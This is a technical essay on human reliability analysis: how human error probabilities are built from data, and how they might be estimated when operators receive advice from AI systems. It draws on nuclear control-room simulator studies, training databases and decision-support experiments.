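# Where human error rates for AI-assisted decisions can come from

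## Human error probabilities and what changes when a machine gives advice

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying the errors people could make in a system and estimating how probable they are. Analysts developed much of it for nuclear power plants and now also use it in rail, aviation, healthcare, offshore engineering and the process industries. Its basic quantity is the human error probability (HEP), which is the number of errors on a task divided by the number of opportunities for error, under stated conditions. If operators misread a certain type of meter 3 times in 1,000 readings, the HEP for that task is 0.003. Analysts put this figure into a wider risk model of the plant, along with the failure rates of pumps and valves.

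Whoever calculates the fraction has to decide whether a misreading that the operator corrects a few seconds later counts as an error, and whether an operator who scans a panel of twenty meters has had one opportunity to miss a fault or twenty. The stated conditions also matter, because the same person does the same task worse with a bad procedure or at three in the morning.

### How an analyst builds an HEP, and from what data

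An analyst seldom has error counts for the exact task at hand, so most methods start from a nominal value for a broad type of task and adjust it for the circumstances. These adjustments are called performance shaping factors. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) defines such a factor as an aspect of the person, environment, organisation or task that improves or worsens performance, and so makes error less or more likely.

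Their own method, SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), is the simplest example of the arithmetic. It starts with a nominal HEP of 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is going on) or 0.001 for action (pressing the button), then applies multipliers for eight factors. For a diagnosis under high stress (multiplier 2) with a poor written procedure (multiplier 5), the HEP is 0.01 × 2 × 5 = 0.10. Boring and Blackman concede that real influences may not multiply this way and may not be independent of each other.

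HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique) follows the same plan with more categories. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) describes nine generic task types and 38 "error producing conditions", each with a maximum multiplier. Unfamiliarity with the task, at about 17, is among the strongest. The analyst judges how much of the condition is present and scales the multiplier accordingly. If half of it applies, the factor is (17 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 9. THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which is older than both, analyzes tasks in more detail. The analyst breaks a task into steps, looks up an HEP for each step in a set of tables, and corrects for factors such as stress and the increased chance of a slip after an earlier one.

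The numbers in those tables come from several kinds of source. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, the draft of the THERP manual, call their probabilities "derived from related performance measures and experience". The handbook's chapter on sources covers power plants, simulators, military and industrial records, field studies, experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. Swain and Guttmann thought the results adequate for comparing one plant layout or procedure with another and for rough comparisons among plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) attributes THERP's values to judgement and sparse data, largely from the 1960s and mostly from outside the nuclear industry.

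Much of this carries over to SPAR-H. Boring and Blackman trace its 0.01 for diagnosis to THERP's median for control-room staff who have 30 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event. The 0.001 for action comes from an estimate in WASH-1400, the American reactor safety study of 1975, for operating a switch by mistake, and from similar entries in THERP. Where the developers found no figure to borrow, they used judgement. In 1995, for example, they gave poor crew dynamics a multiplier of 10 because they likened a crew with poor dynamics to one that had no training or no procedures. Later versions, which drew on HEART for this factor, use 2 for diagnosis and 5 for action.

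HEART dates from 1985. Bell and Williams recall that human factors data were then hard to find and in some areas hardly existed. They later assessed about 25,000 papers and other sources, of which 180 met their criteria (real error counts, at least ten participants per condition, people representative of the working population). They judged 32 of HEART's 38 conditions fit for purpose, but a condition also passed if nobody had published anything to challenge it, so the result is weaker than it may sound. Their revised multiplier for having more team members than necessary rests on three studies, the newest of which is about driving tests. They also added two conditions, distraction and time of day, neither of which concerns advice from a machine.

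A generic estimate can still be a starting point even if its data are old and limited, and later evidence can then correct it. Machine advice raises a different problem that better data of the same kind would not solve.

### Four cases instead of one

A conventional human error probability (HEP) describes a person performing a task. If a machine is involved, the analyst usually gives it a separate failure rate. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) notes this separation and gives typical figures from layer of protection analysis, a chemical industry method that multiplies the failure probabilities of successive safeguards. A control loop fails with probability 0.01, and an operator fails to respond properly to an alarm with probability 0.1, so both fail with probability 0.001.

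Multiplying the machine's failure probability by the operator's is sound only if the operator's chance of failing is the same whether or not the machine has failed. That assumption does not hold when the machine gives advice, because advice is meant to influence the person who reads it. An operator who has just read a confident wrong recommendation does not have the same chance of failing as one who has read nothing.

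For a task with two options (shut the valve or leave it open, tumour or no tumour), each assisted decision falls into one of four cases. The advice is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it. Three quantities describe how often each case occurs:

- q, the share of advice that is wrong;
- a, the wrong-advice acceptance rate, which is the share of advice failures in which the person goes along with the machine;
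- r, the right-advice rejection rate, which is the share of correct advice that the person rejects or ignores.

With only two options, rejecting wrong advice means choosing correctly, and rejecting right advice means choosing wrongly. Errors therefore arise in two of the four cases, and

P(error) = q·a + (1 − q)·r.

Suppose that q = 0.05, a = 0.40 and r = 0.03. These are illustrative values, and 10,000 decisions would divide as follows.

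| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong (500) | 200 errors | 300 correct decisions |
| Advice right (9,500) | 9,215 correct decisions | 285 errors |

The error probability is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0200 + 0.0285 = 0.0485. More than half of the errors come from people rejecting good advice, although they do so only 3% of the time, because 95% of the advice is good. Halving a would reduce the total to 0.0385, and halving r would reduce it to about 0.034.

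The machine alone would have been wrong in 0.05 of cases, so the person in this example adds almost nothing to overall accuracy. In general the person improves on the machine only if (1 − q)·r is smaller than q·(1 − a), that is, if the good advice spoiled is less than the bad advice caught. With q and a as above, r has to stay below about 0.032. (This counts all errors alike. If following a wrong recommendation can wreck a plant while rejecting a right one costs an hour's production, the analyst will want the two terms separately anyway.)

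A second person who accepts 97% of wrong advice and never rejects right advice has an error probability of 0.05 × 0.97, which is also 0.0485. An analyst who had recorded only the overall HEP could not tell the two people apart. But if the machine is given less familiar cases and q doubles to 0.10, the first person's error probability rises to 0.067 and the second's to 0.097. The overall HEP is therefore reliable only at the value of q for which it was measured. Even the separate rates of accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice may not hold exactly when q changes, since people can change how much they trust a machine as its reliability changes.

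The terms also need different data. Estimating q requires no human subjects, only a set of the machine's outputs from realistic use and a reference standard, meaning the test, follow-up or expert judgement that is treated as the truth. Estimating r requires the person's final decisions on cases where the advice was right, which are plentiful. Estimating a requires final decisions on cases where the advice failed, which become scarcer as the machine improves. Of 1,000 assisted decisions in the example, 950 can be used to estimate r and 50 to estimate a.

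The rate a counts all agreement with wrong advice, but some of those people would have made the same mistake unaided, particularly if the cases the machine gets wrong are also hard for humans. This does not affect the total risk, but measuring the effect of the advice itself requires a comparison group without it. In tasks with more than two options, a person can reject wrong advice and still choose badly. If people who reject wrong advice do so with probability e, the first term becomes q·[a + (1 − a)·e]. Neither version covers slips in carrying out a decision, for which a method like SPAR-H adds a separate action HEP.

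### Commission and omission

Advice can fail by recommending something wrong or by leaving out a needed warning, and people err differently in the two cases. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) credits Alan Swain, THERP's main author, with HRA's distinction between errors of commission, which are incorrect or unnecessary actions, and errors of omission, which are failures to perform a required action. Research on automation uses these terms more narrowly. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy because the software marked healthy tissue. An error of omission is missing something the machine did not flag, as when the radiologist passes over a tumour the software left unmarked.

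False flags and missed warnings both belong under a, because silence from a warning system amounts to advice that nothing is wrong. People may still accept them at quite different rates. If the 5% of wrong advice consists of 4% false flags, of which people accept 30%, and 1% missed warnings, of which they accept 80%, the contribution to error is 0.04 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.020, the same as before, and the pooled a is again 0.40. An experiment that tested only false flags would have produced a rate of 0.30, from which nobody could have inferred the 0.80 for missed warnings.

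The established methods are also weakest on errors of commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission observed in its 2006 evaluation that only the most recent methods attempted to deal with them. One of these, ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), relies on a panel of experts who know the plant to estimate the error probability. An analyst who wants a value for following wrong advice will therefore find few older tables to consult.

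### No category for AI

Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) discuss this gap most directly, in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that HRA methods use fixed sets of task types and context factors, none of them made for AI, and that anything outside those sets is difficult to include. Some existing factors could serve for the time being. SPAR-H's factor for ergonomics and the human-machine interface already covers the adequacy of software. An analyst could also treat the AI as a source of complexity, or ask whether operators have enough training to deal with it. If people came to regard the AI as a colleague, which the three researchers considered science fiction in 2024, an analyst could even rate it under teamwork. But nobody set the values of these factors with AI in mind, and the researchers conclude that static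 HRA, if analysts keep using it, ideally needs new task types and factors.

One stopgap is to use the "missing/misleading" level of SPAR-H's interface factor, which seems to fit wrong advice. Its multiplier of 50 raises the nominal error probability for diagnosis from 0.01 to 0.5. Boring and Blackman explain that the 50 derives from a THERP entry for manual controls whose design goes against what most people expect, such as a knob that turns the wrong way. The 0.5 might be close to the true value for some AI system, but the origin of the multiplier gives no reason to think so.

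Adding a new factor with a single multiplier would not be enough either. Suppose the error rate is 0.10 without advice, 0.03 when the advice is right and 0.40 when it is wrong. The multiplier is then 0.3 for right advice and 4 for wrong advice. An average of the two is valid only for the mix of right and wrong advice used to calculate it.

More recent methods have finer categories. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gathered human error data through an extensive literature review for IDHEAS, its newer family of methods, and Wen lists the 20 factors that these data cover. An analyst could make a reasonable case for applying two of them, "information availability and reliability" and the transparency of the system to personnel, to machine advice, but neither is specifically about advice that a person may accept or reject.

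Skogstad and colleagues point out that some AI systems keep learning after installation, so an analysis of how they behave and how people respond to them soon goes out of date. This affects every number an analyst might collect. As a system improves, its users may also check it less and lose some of their skill, until they are only formally part of the decision. In the notation above, q falls while a rises. Skogstad and colleagues think it would be easy to be too optimistic about people who rarely have to act and must then suddenly take control. Their paper draws on professional experience and interviews and contains no measured error rates, so only data on assisted decisions can show how large these changes are.

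Several kinds of studies and records could supply such data, including the control-room simulator studies that nuclear HRA already uses. They differ in which of the three quantities they can help estimate.

| Candidate source | q (advice wrong) | a (wrong advice accepted) | r (right advice rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook values (THERP, HEART, SPAR-H) | No | Rough starting point at best | Rough starting point at best |
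| Control-room simulators without an advisory system | No | No, only unaided error | No, only unaided error |
| Simulator experiments with machine advice | No, the experimenter sets it | Yes | Yes |
| Online experiments with lay participants | No, the experimenter sets it | Yes, for lay people | Yes, for lay people |
| Clinical reader studies | Only for the chosen cases | Yes, if results separate right from wrong advice | Yes, on the same condition |
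| Logs of deployed systems | Yes, where someone checks the truth | Only where someone checks the truth | Only where someone checks the truth |
| Takeover experiments in automated driving | No, the experimenter sets it | Yes, as late or missed takeovers | Seldom |
| Disengagement reports from automated driving | Partly | No | No |
| Flight data and cockpit observation | Partly | Partly | Partly |

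## Control-room simulators and the error databases built from them

A full-scope simulator is a replica of a control room connected to a computer model of the reactor. Licensed operators can use it to work through an accident that their own plant has never had, and every crew can face the same accident. The experimenters script the accident, decide in advance what a crew must do and by when, and run the scenario with each crew. The number of crews that fail divided by the number that tried is a human error probability (HEP) for that task under those conditions.

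Defining success takes the most judgement. Some tasks have a natural deadline, such as the moment when a steam generator boils dry. For tasks without one, *The International HRA Empirical Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2014, set its own time limits. It based some on the physics of the plant and others on what instructors expected of a crew, and it concedes that limits based on instructors' expectations can make "failure" somewhat artificial. In one task, all fourteen crews found and isolated a leaking steam generator, but one took too long. The results table counts that crew as a failure, which makes the observed error rate 1/14, or about 0.07, but the executive summary counts all fourteen crews as successful.

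### Fourteen crews at Halden

The experiments took place in HAMMLAB (Halden Human-Machine Laboratory), a research simulator in Halden, Norway, that reproduces a pressurised water reactor, where hot water from the core runs through thin tubes in the steam generators and boils a separate supply of water outside them. Fourteen crews from the same plant went through two types of accident. In a tube rupture, radioactive water leaks into the separate supply, and the crew has to work out which generator is leaking, isolate it, and then cool and depressurise the reactor. In a loss of feedwater, the generators run out of water to boil. If the crew cannot restore the supply, its last resort is "bleed and feed", letting hot fluid out of the reactor circuit through valves and pumping cold water in.

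Each crew met both accidents in a basic and a complex version. The experimenters kept simulator logs, filmed the operators with fixed and head-mounted cameras, and interviewed them afterwards. Thirteen teams of analysts, who had a detailed description of the scenarios but no results, predicted the HEPs with the methods they normally used. Simulator problems reduced the number of usable runs for the loss of feedwater from fourteen to ten.

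Conditions differed somewhat from those at the home plant. The crews were used to panels and alarm tiles but worked at screens, after some training on the new interface. Each crew had only three people and lacked the operator who normally looks after the turbine side. The NRC notes that this left less capacity for monitoring in the complex loss of feedwater scenario, so the failure rates there may be higher than a full crew would produce.

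For the complex versions, the designers hid symptoms, often by making instruments fail. A false gauge reading is the closest thing in these runs to wrong output from a machine, although a gauge does not give advice. The table compares three tasks done with accurate instrument readings to the same tasks done with missing or false ones.

| Task | What the instruments showed | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
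| Shut off a leaking relief valve within five minutes | Valve "open" (true) | 0 of 7 |
| Same task | Valve "closed" (false) | 7 of 7 |
| Identify and isolate the ruptured steam generator | Radiation signals present | 1 of 14 |
| Same task, after a steam line break | Radiation signals missing | 7 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators are dry | Water levels correct | 0 of 10 |
| Same task | Two of three water levels falsely high | 7 of 10 |

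The relief valve gives the clearest comparison. All the crews had used this valve to lower the reactor pressure, and in every run it failed to close fully and kept leaking. Half the crews saw an indicator showing "open", and all of them closed the backup valve behind it, as they had practised twice a year. The other half saw "closed", carried on with the procedure, and missed the leak. They could have found it from the pressure and level in the tank that collects the discharge, but nothing prompted them to check. Clearer signs appeared after the five minutes were over. The error rate of 7 out of 7 therefore covers only the first five minutes and gives little indication of how long the mistake would have lasted.

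In the scenario with false water levels, the counts do not show why crews succeeded or failed. The procedure required crews to start bleed and feed when two of the three levels fell below 12%, but two readings were stuck above that value, so the condition could never be met. Three crews still started in time. Only one did so because its reactor operator noticed that the levels made no sense and persuaded the supervisor. The other two had accidentally let the reactor pressure rise, which met an alternative condition in the same procedure. Two of the crews that failed had also suspected the readings, but both were busy trying to restore the water supply, and in one the supervisor did not share the operators' doubts, so they started four and seven minutes after the generators were empty.

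An analyst could therefore reasonably put the share of crews that went along with the false levels at 7 in 10, judging by outcome, or 9 in 10, judging by whether the crew acted on a correct diagnosis. The same choice arises with machine advice, because a person can distrust a recommendation and still do nothing about it, or avoid its consequences by luck.

All seven failing crews started bleed and feed within the next 25 minutes, one with about a minute to spare. Most of the analyst teams had predicted much worse, following the usual rule, derived from THERP, that a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail again. In the simulator, the evidence improved with time because the level trends became flat lines that were hard to mistake for real measurements. How soon a person recovers from a wrong indication seems to depend heavily on what else the plant shows, which a fixed rule about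 repeated failure leaves out.

### What so few crews can show

Suppose that all fourteen crews succeed at a task. If the true HEP is p and the crews are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^14:

| True HEP | Probability that 14 of 14 crews succeed |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.9999 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 |

Fourteen runs without a failure make an HEP of 0.2 implausible, but they can hardly distinguish 0.01 from 0.00001, because fourteen successes are the expected result in both cases. The NRC's 90% uncertainty interval for this result goes from 0.0001 to 0.13, about three orders of magnitude. In *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, Bye (2018), who helped run the study, quotes its conclusion that such data give no strong evidence for HEPs much lower than 0.05 to 0.1.

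Frequent failure is much easier to measure. The same type of calculation puts the HEP above about 0.77 for seven failures in seven runs, and below about 0.23 for no failures in seven. The two relief-valve groups therefore clearly differ, despite their small size.

This matters for the choice of source because the two rates that describe a person's response to advice may differ greatly in size. If people accept wrong advice 40% of the time, an experiment with fourteen crews will typically record five or six acceptances, enough to place the rate between about 0.2 and 0.6. That range is crude but useful to someone who has no figure at all. If people reject right advice 3% of the time, about two in three such experiments will record no rejections. A small crew study can therefore give a rough estimate of a (the wrong-advice acceptance rate) but almost no information about r (the right-advice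 rejection rate), which contributed more than half of the errors in the earlier worked example.

The study was meant to test HRA methods, and the hard tasks were again the informative ones. Many methods gave HEPs that were too low for these tasks. One team used ASEP, a shortened version of THERP, and predicted 0.025 for the relief valve with the false indicator, which every crew in that group missed. The team assumed that diagnosis was over once the crew had entered the right procedure, so it left out the thinking that operators still have to do while following one. The methods also disagreed. Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the HEPs for a single tube-rupture task could span two orders of magnitude, and no method was consistently the most cautious.

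With few exceptions, only one team applied each method, so nobody could tell how much of the disagreement came from the methods and how much from the teams. In a follow-up, the US HRA Empirical Study, several teams applied the same method, and crews ran the same scenarios on an American plant's training simulator. Bye reports that the crew data were about as useful as those from the earlier study.

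### Why failures seldom had one cause

By 2018 the Halden project had grown well beyond its original fourteen crews. Bye counts more than ten major data collections since 2006, with sixty crews (eleven of them American), over thirty scenarios including variants, and more than 250 simulator runs. That is a lot of evidence for this kind of research, but it averages only eight or nine runs per scenario.

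The researchers had hoped to learn from the runs which performance shaping factor, such as too little time, a bad procedure or a poor display, was to blame for each failure. Bye says they expected this to be fairly easy, but it was not. They could usually tell from the recordings where a crew had gone wrong, but several factors were nearly always present at once and affected each other. For example, a crew might fail with a poor procedure that a better-trained crew would have coped with, so either the procedure or the training could be blamed. Bye remarks that training often "trumped all", since operators can learn ways around a bad procedure or display. Factors such as time pressure and experience were also hard to observe.

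His explanation is that the experiment did not vary these factors. To attribute an effect to a factor, a researcher has to change it and hold the rest steady. Complexity was the only factor the study deliberately changed throughout, and it did make the tasks harder. The relief valve came close to being a second, small-scale manipulation, which is why its result is much easier to interpret than the others. Anyone trying to estimate an "AI advice" multiplier from recordings of ordinary simulator runs will have the same problem, because the estimate requires advice that is right for some crews and wrong for others in otherwise equal conditions.

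Bye also summarises a Halden study by Massaiu and Holmgren (2014) in which American crews faced situations that their emergency procedures did not quite fit. Crews that followed the procedures strictly generally did worse, and every crew handled something inappropriately in every scenario. A written procedure is also a form of advice, but it does not change with the situation, and these crews had to notice for themselves when it no longer applied. Massaiu and Holmgren conclude that an HRA of such situations must cover more than errors of omission.

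Halden has also tried to get around the shortage of data with "micro-tasks", in which an operator looks at a display, or at a simulator frozen in one state, and answers a simple question about it in less than twenty seconds. A session of micro-tasks yields many more answers than a session of full simulated accidents. In one comparison of digital and conventional displays, the type of task (a simple check or a calculation) affected the error rate more than the type of display did. Micro-tasks lack context, however, because the operator faces no developing accident and has no colleague who might object. Bye warns that such results provide little information about decisions that depend on the situation.

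### Counting errors in ordinary training

Showing with 95% confidence that a human error probability (HEP) is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. No laboratory will pay for that many runs, but plants already train their operators in simulators every year. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compares two systems that collect data from this training.

SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application) is the NRC's simulator database. The plant's own staff enter the data. They divide each malfunction in a scenario into "training objective elements", such as identifying the ruptured steam generator or starting the cooldown, and judge whether the crew performed each one satisfactorily. One tube rupture with a stuck valve has fourteen such elements. Each element also has a cognitive type (detecting, understanding, deciding or acting)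 and a description of its context, including workload, available time, the clarity of the signal and the amount of communication needed. The published examples come from a version of the database that held about 18,000 data points from a plant with a conventional control room.

Even this is sparse once an analyst asks for a particular context. Depending on the cognitive type, SACADA's categories allow between 60,000 and 3 million combinations, far more than there are data points. Analysts therefore pool different tasks that have the same or a similar context, on the assumption that people are about equally reliable in all of them. One of the analyses that Kim and colleagues describe, by James Chang of the NRC, did this for bleed and feed after a loss of all feedwater:

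| Part of the task | Unsatisfactory | Pooled data points | HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the signal that calls for the emergency procedure | 2 | 155 | 0.013 |
| Make the decisions in that procedure | 4 | 1,169 | 0.0034 |
| Carry out the actions | 1 | 420 | 0.0024 |

The crew fails if any part fails, so the HEP for the whole is 1 − (1 − 0.013)(1 − 0.0034)(1 − 0.0024), or about 0.019. The 1,169 decisions were of many kinds, made in circumstances Chang judged to be similar to those of the bleed-and-feed decision. The failure counts are also small. By the calculation used above for the Halden crews, one failure in 420 is compatible with an HEP anywhere from about 0.0004 to 0.009.

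Two other groups analysed the same task with SACADA data and arrived at 0.039 and 0.061. Part of the difference came from how broadly they defined the task. The group that got 0.039 divided it into eleven elements, where Chang had three. The group that got 0.061 used Chang's three elements but accepted only data points with exactly the same context, and for the decisions alone it obtained 0.053, more than fifteen times Chang's figure. It also used a Bayesian model, but gave the prior so little weight that the data dominated. Even with 18,000 observations, the choice of which ones to count as similar changed the estimate more than most performance shaping factors would.

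HuREX (Human Reliability data Extraction), from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, relies less on the plant's staff. HRA specialists review the videos and simulator logs and divide the work into "primitive tasks", the smallest steps that a written instruction calls for. "Verify valve A has opened" counts as two, because the supervisor has to ask for the check and another operator has to read the indicator. The table from a simulator of the Korean APR1400 reactor and its fully digital control room has 45,000 rows and 60 columns. Each row records one primitive task, its result, whether an error was an omission or a commission, and the conditions.

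The 45,000 rows are not independent trials, because a single run produces many rows from the same crew in the same accident. A crew that has misunderstood the situation may make errors in several rows for the same reason.

The institute's EMBRACE method (Empirical data-Based crew Reliability Assessment and Cognitive Error analysis) turns this table into HEPs. The analyst picks out the primitive tasks in the emergency procedure that the outcome depends on. A regression on the HuREX data has already determined which conditions matter for each type of task, and decision trees give the error probability under those conditions. For gathering information it is 0.00043, or about 4.5 times that if the operators have something else urgent to do. These values come from the regression and, unlike Chang's, have no simple count of failures and opportunities attached. The analyst then adds up the probabilities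 for the critical steps and reduces the total to account for errors that somebody would catch and correct.

For bleed and feed, the error probabilities of the steps add up to 0.078. The analyst halves this to 0.039 because a later step in the procedure checks the result. HuREX has simulator data on how often operators correct themselves or each other (they fail to in 50% to 90% of cases, depending on the task), but for other ways of catching an error, including a later check like this one, EMBRACE uses values based on an older HRA rule.

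Kim and colleagues attribute the differences between the SACADA and HuREX results to the plants, the time available and the actions required, and advise against using the HEPs elsewhere without further analysis. All four estimates still lie between 0.019 and 0.061. At Halden, none of ten crews failed to start bleed and feed when the water-level readings were correct, which fits that range, but seven out of ten failed when the readings were wrong. The deadlines and plants differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but an analyst who applied a training-based HEP of 0.04 to a crew with false readings could underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than ten.

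Routine training alone is unlikely to close this gap. The Halden crews practised the loss of feedwater with bleed and feed only every six years, and normally without failed level readings. Bye says that very difficult situations are rare and seldom part of standard training, so research studies will still have to supply the data on them. He considers training records the better source for easy, frequent tasks, if analysts can say which situations are alike.

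### IDHEAS-DATA

The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) combines error rates from nuclear operations and simulators with rates from other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. To bring results as different as a driving experiment and a reactor scenario into one format, NRC staff assign every result to a failed mental function (detection, understanding, decision-making, action or coordination between teams) and to one or more of the twenty IDHEAS factors.

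The results fill 27 tables. Three list base HEPs for unfamiliar situations, for incomplete or unreliable information, and for complex tasks. Seventeen list weights for factors such as noise, fatigue or the quality of the interface. A weight is the error rate with the factor present divided by the error rate without it. If people make 2 errors in 100 trials in quiet and 6 in 100 in noise, the weight for noise is 3. The other seven tables cover topics such as combinations of factors, the time people need, recovery from errors, and situations in which a large share of people failed.

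The arithmetic also differs from SPAR-H's. Leaving aside corrections for interaction and recovery, which are 1 unless there is a reason to change them, the HEP is

base HEP × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …].

Two factors with weights of 2 and 5 therefore multiply the base HEP by 6, whereas SPAR-H would multiply it by 10, the product of the weights.

Xing and colleagues label the report a draft with data up to 2019. They warn that nobody has independently verified the data points and recommend that practitioners check them before use. Assigning each study to a function and a factor also takes a good deal of judgement, so the size of the collection does not make a given entry reliable.

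None of the 27 tables is specifically for automation or decision aids. Results from a study of a decision aid could be listed under unreliable information, system transparency or the interface, so an analyst has to search entry by entry. The original study is more useful than its entry in the table, because the raw results may let the analyst separate cases where the aid was right from cases where it was wrong.

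### What the records leave out

Neither the conditions that Kim and colleagues list for SACADA nor the columns they show from HuREX record what a machine recommended, whether it was right, or whether the crew followed it. The closest is a HuREX column for whether an indicator had failed. This is not among the conditions that the regression found significant, although the effect of false readings at Halden suggests it could be one of the strongest influences on error. The reason may be that the column describes the whole scenario rather than each step. In the sample rows, it has the same value for a reactivity check and a check of the electricity supply. If a crew reads one failed gauge and fourteen working ones, the column records a failed indicator for all fifteen readings, which obscures the failed gauge's effect on its own reading.

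Similarly, if a plant with SACADA installed an advisory system, the database would count two decisions with the same workload, time and procedure as the same context, even if the advice was right in one case and wrong in the other. The pooled HEP would hold only for the share of wrong advice in the training scenarios. Instructors would probably include failures far more often than the real system produces them, since much of the purpose of training is to practice handling failures.

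A simple remedy is to record the recommendation at each step, whether it was correct at that moment, and what the crew did. The simulator tracks the true state of the plant, so in many cases its log could show whether the advice was correct without a panel of experts. HuREX's analysts already extract more detail than this from their videos. But these data can't be collected until crews train in the simulator with an advisory system that is sometimes wrong.

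## Simulator experiments in which operators receive machine advice

Researchers have been testing advisory systems in control-room simulators for more than thirty years, mostly in small studies of whether the system helps. To estimate an error rate, they would also need runs in which the advice is wrong and a count of the operators who followed it.

### Expert systems for reactor operators

In the spring of 1991, the Halden project tested DISKET (Diagnosis System Using Knowledge Engineering Technique), a rule-based program from the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute that diagnoses plant disturbances. According to *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*, nuclear operators on a full-scope reactor simulator produced better diagnoses with DISKET than without it. Operators with DISKET also followed a direct, narrow line of search, while those without it searched much more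 widely and with less focus.

A narrow search saves time if the program has found the right fault, but otherwise the operator may skip the readings that would reveal the mistake. The 1991 result is therefore a reason to suspect that operators would accept wrong advice fairly often. It can't be used to estimate a (the wrong-advice acceptance rate) or r (the right-advice rejection rate), because an overall gain in diagnostic quality does not separate right advice from wrong advice.

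More than twenty years later, Idaho National Laboratory built a more elaborate system called COSS (Computerized Operator Support System). Its diagnostic program, PROAID, came from Argonne National Laboratory and uses the plant's sensor readings to detect faults such as leaks and blockages. COSS then highlights the suspect component on a diagram of the pipes, recommends a response, and opens the relevant procedure on screen with current plant values filled in. *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2015) describes a planned evaluation of the accuracy of the diagnoses and of operators' trust in the automation and compliance with it. Those measurements would have come close to the three quantities an analyst needs.

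Two crews of three licensed operators came to Idaho for the trials in August 2016, and a third crew from the same plant followed a year later. In *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)*, Ulrich, Lew and colleagues (2017) explain that licensed operators are scarce and expensive, and that performance figures from so few people would have limited validity. The researchers relied on group discussions and asked operators to think aloud.

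In 2016, each crew dealt with a failed temperature controller on three versions of a control board: the existing analogue one, a partly digital one, and one with COSS. The researchers did not publish response times. Even if they had, some of the difference between the boards could have come from crews having seen the fault before, because the failure unfolded in much the same way each time.

The 2017 crew worked with live diagnoses. In one run, PROAID detected a small coolant leak within 18 seconds, whereas the ordinary alarms would have taken 26 minutes. It could not tell whether the fault was a break or a blockage, and could only narrow the location to a stretch of pipe. In another run, a pump seal leaked too slowly to set off any alarm. COSS identified the seal as the source, and the operators confirmed the diagnosis from pressure readings within two minutes. These runs show that early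 advice can help a crew when it is correct or only imprecise. Ulrich and colleagues report no run in which COSS identified the wrong fault.

The operators themselves worried that a wrong diagnosis would draw their attention away from the real cause, and they wanted to see how PROAID had reached its conclusions so that they could check them. Ulrich and colleagues answer that an operator can quickly dismiss a warning, and that the display shows the suspect component next to related readings. A trial with wrong advice would be needed to find out whether a busy crew would use those readings to catch a mistake. Three crews would be too few for a precise estimate. Even if all three had rejected a wrong diagnosis, the 95% upper bound on the true acceptance rate would have been 0.63.

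In a simpler version of COSS for the turbine, it is harder to define what counts as accepting wrong advice. When the system classified a sensor as faulty, it replaced the reading with its own estimate and displayed a message about the change. If the estimate is wrong, the operator has no recommendation to reject and has to distrust a number on the display. The system also showed a zero in a blue box when it had detected no fault. A zero during a real fault would be a visible missed warning, so it would be fairly easy to count how many operators accepted it.

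### Students at a simulated formaldehyde plant

Researchers can get larger samples by recruiting students. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students used a support system to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. The students had backgrounds similar to those of new operators and had to pass a qualification test first. With the system, they made 25% fewer errors and decided 25% faster.

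A reduction in total errors helps someone decide whether to buy the system, but it doesn't determine a and r, since people with quite different values of the two can have the same total. An experiment in which the advice was always right would contain no information about a.

The most detailed work of this kind uses a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, divided 92 volunteers equally into four groups. Most were master's students in chemical engineering. The first group had procedures on paper and a list of alarms in no order of importance. The second also had paper, but with alarms coloured by priority. The third had procedures on screen, and the fourth had the screen procedures plus a box with suggestions from an AI system. After an hour of training, each person dealt with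 three events of increasing difficulty:

- The pressure controller of the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to adjust a nitrogen valve by hand.
- The nitrogen valve itself fails, and the operator has to switch to a slow backup supply while reducing the power of a pump.
- A temperature controller fails along with the manual control for the cooling water, and the operator has to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating until someone repairs the fault.

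The AI system combined two models. A probabilistic model built from expert knowledge identified the fault and selected the relevant steps of the procedure. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in the simulator), calculated the exact setting for a valve or cooler. If this setting fell outside the first model's range of reasonable values, the display showed only the range. This check would have removed some bad suggestions before anyone saw them.

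Abbas and colleagues compared the third and fourth groups, which differed only in whether they had the suggestion box. They report a total of 47 people, but their group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48. The group with AI reacted sooner, brought the plant back to normal faster, and stayed closer to the prescribed control actions. They reported a lower workload but scored lower on situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what the plant was doing and what would happen next.

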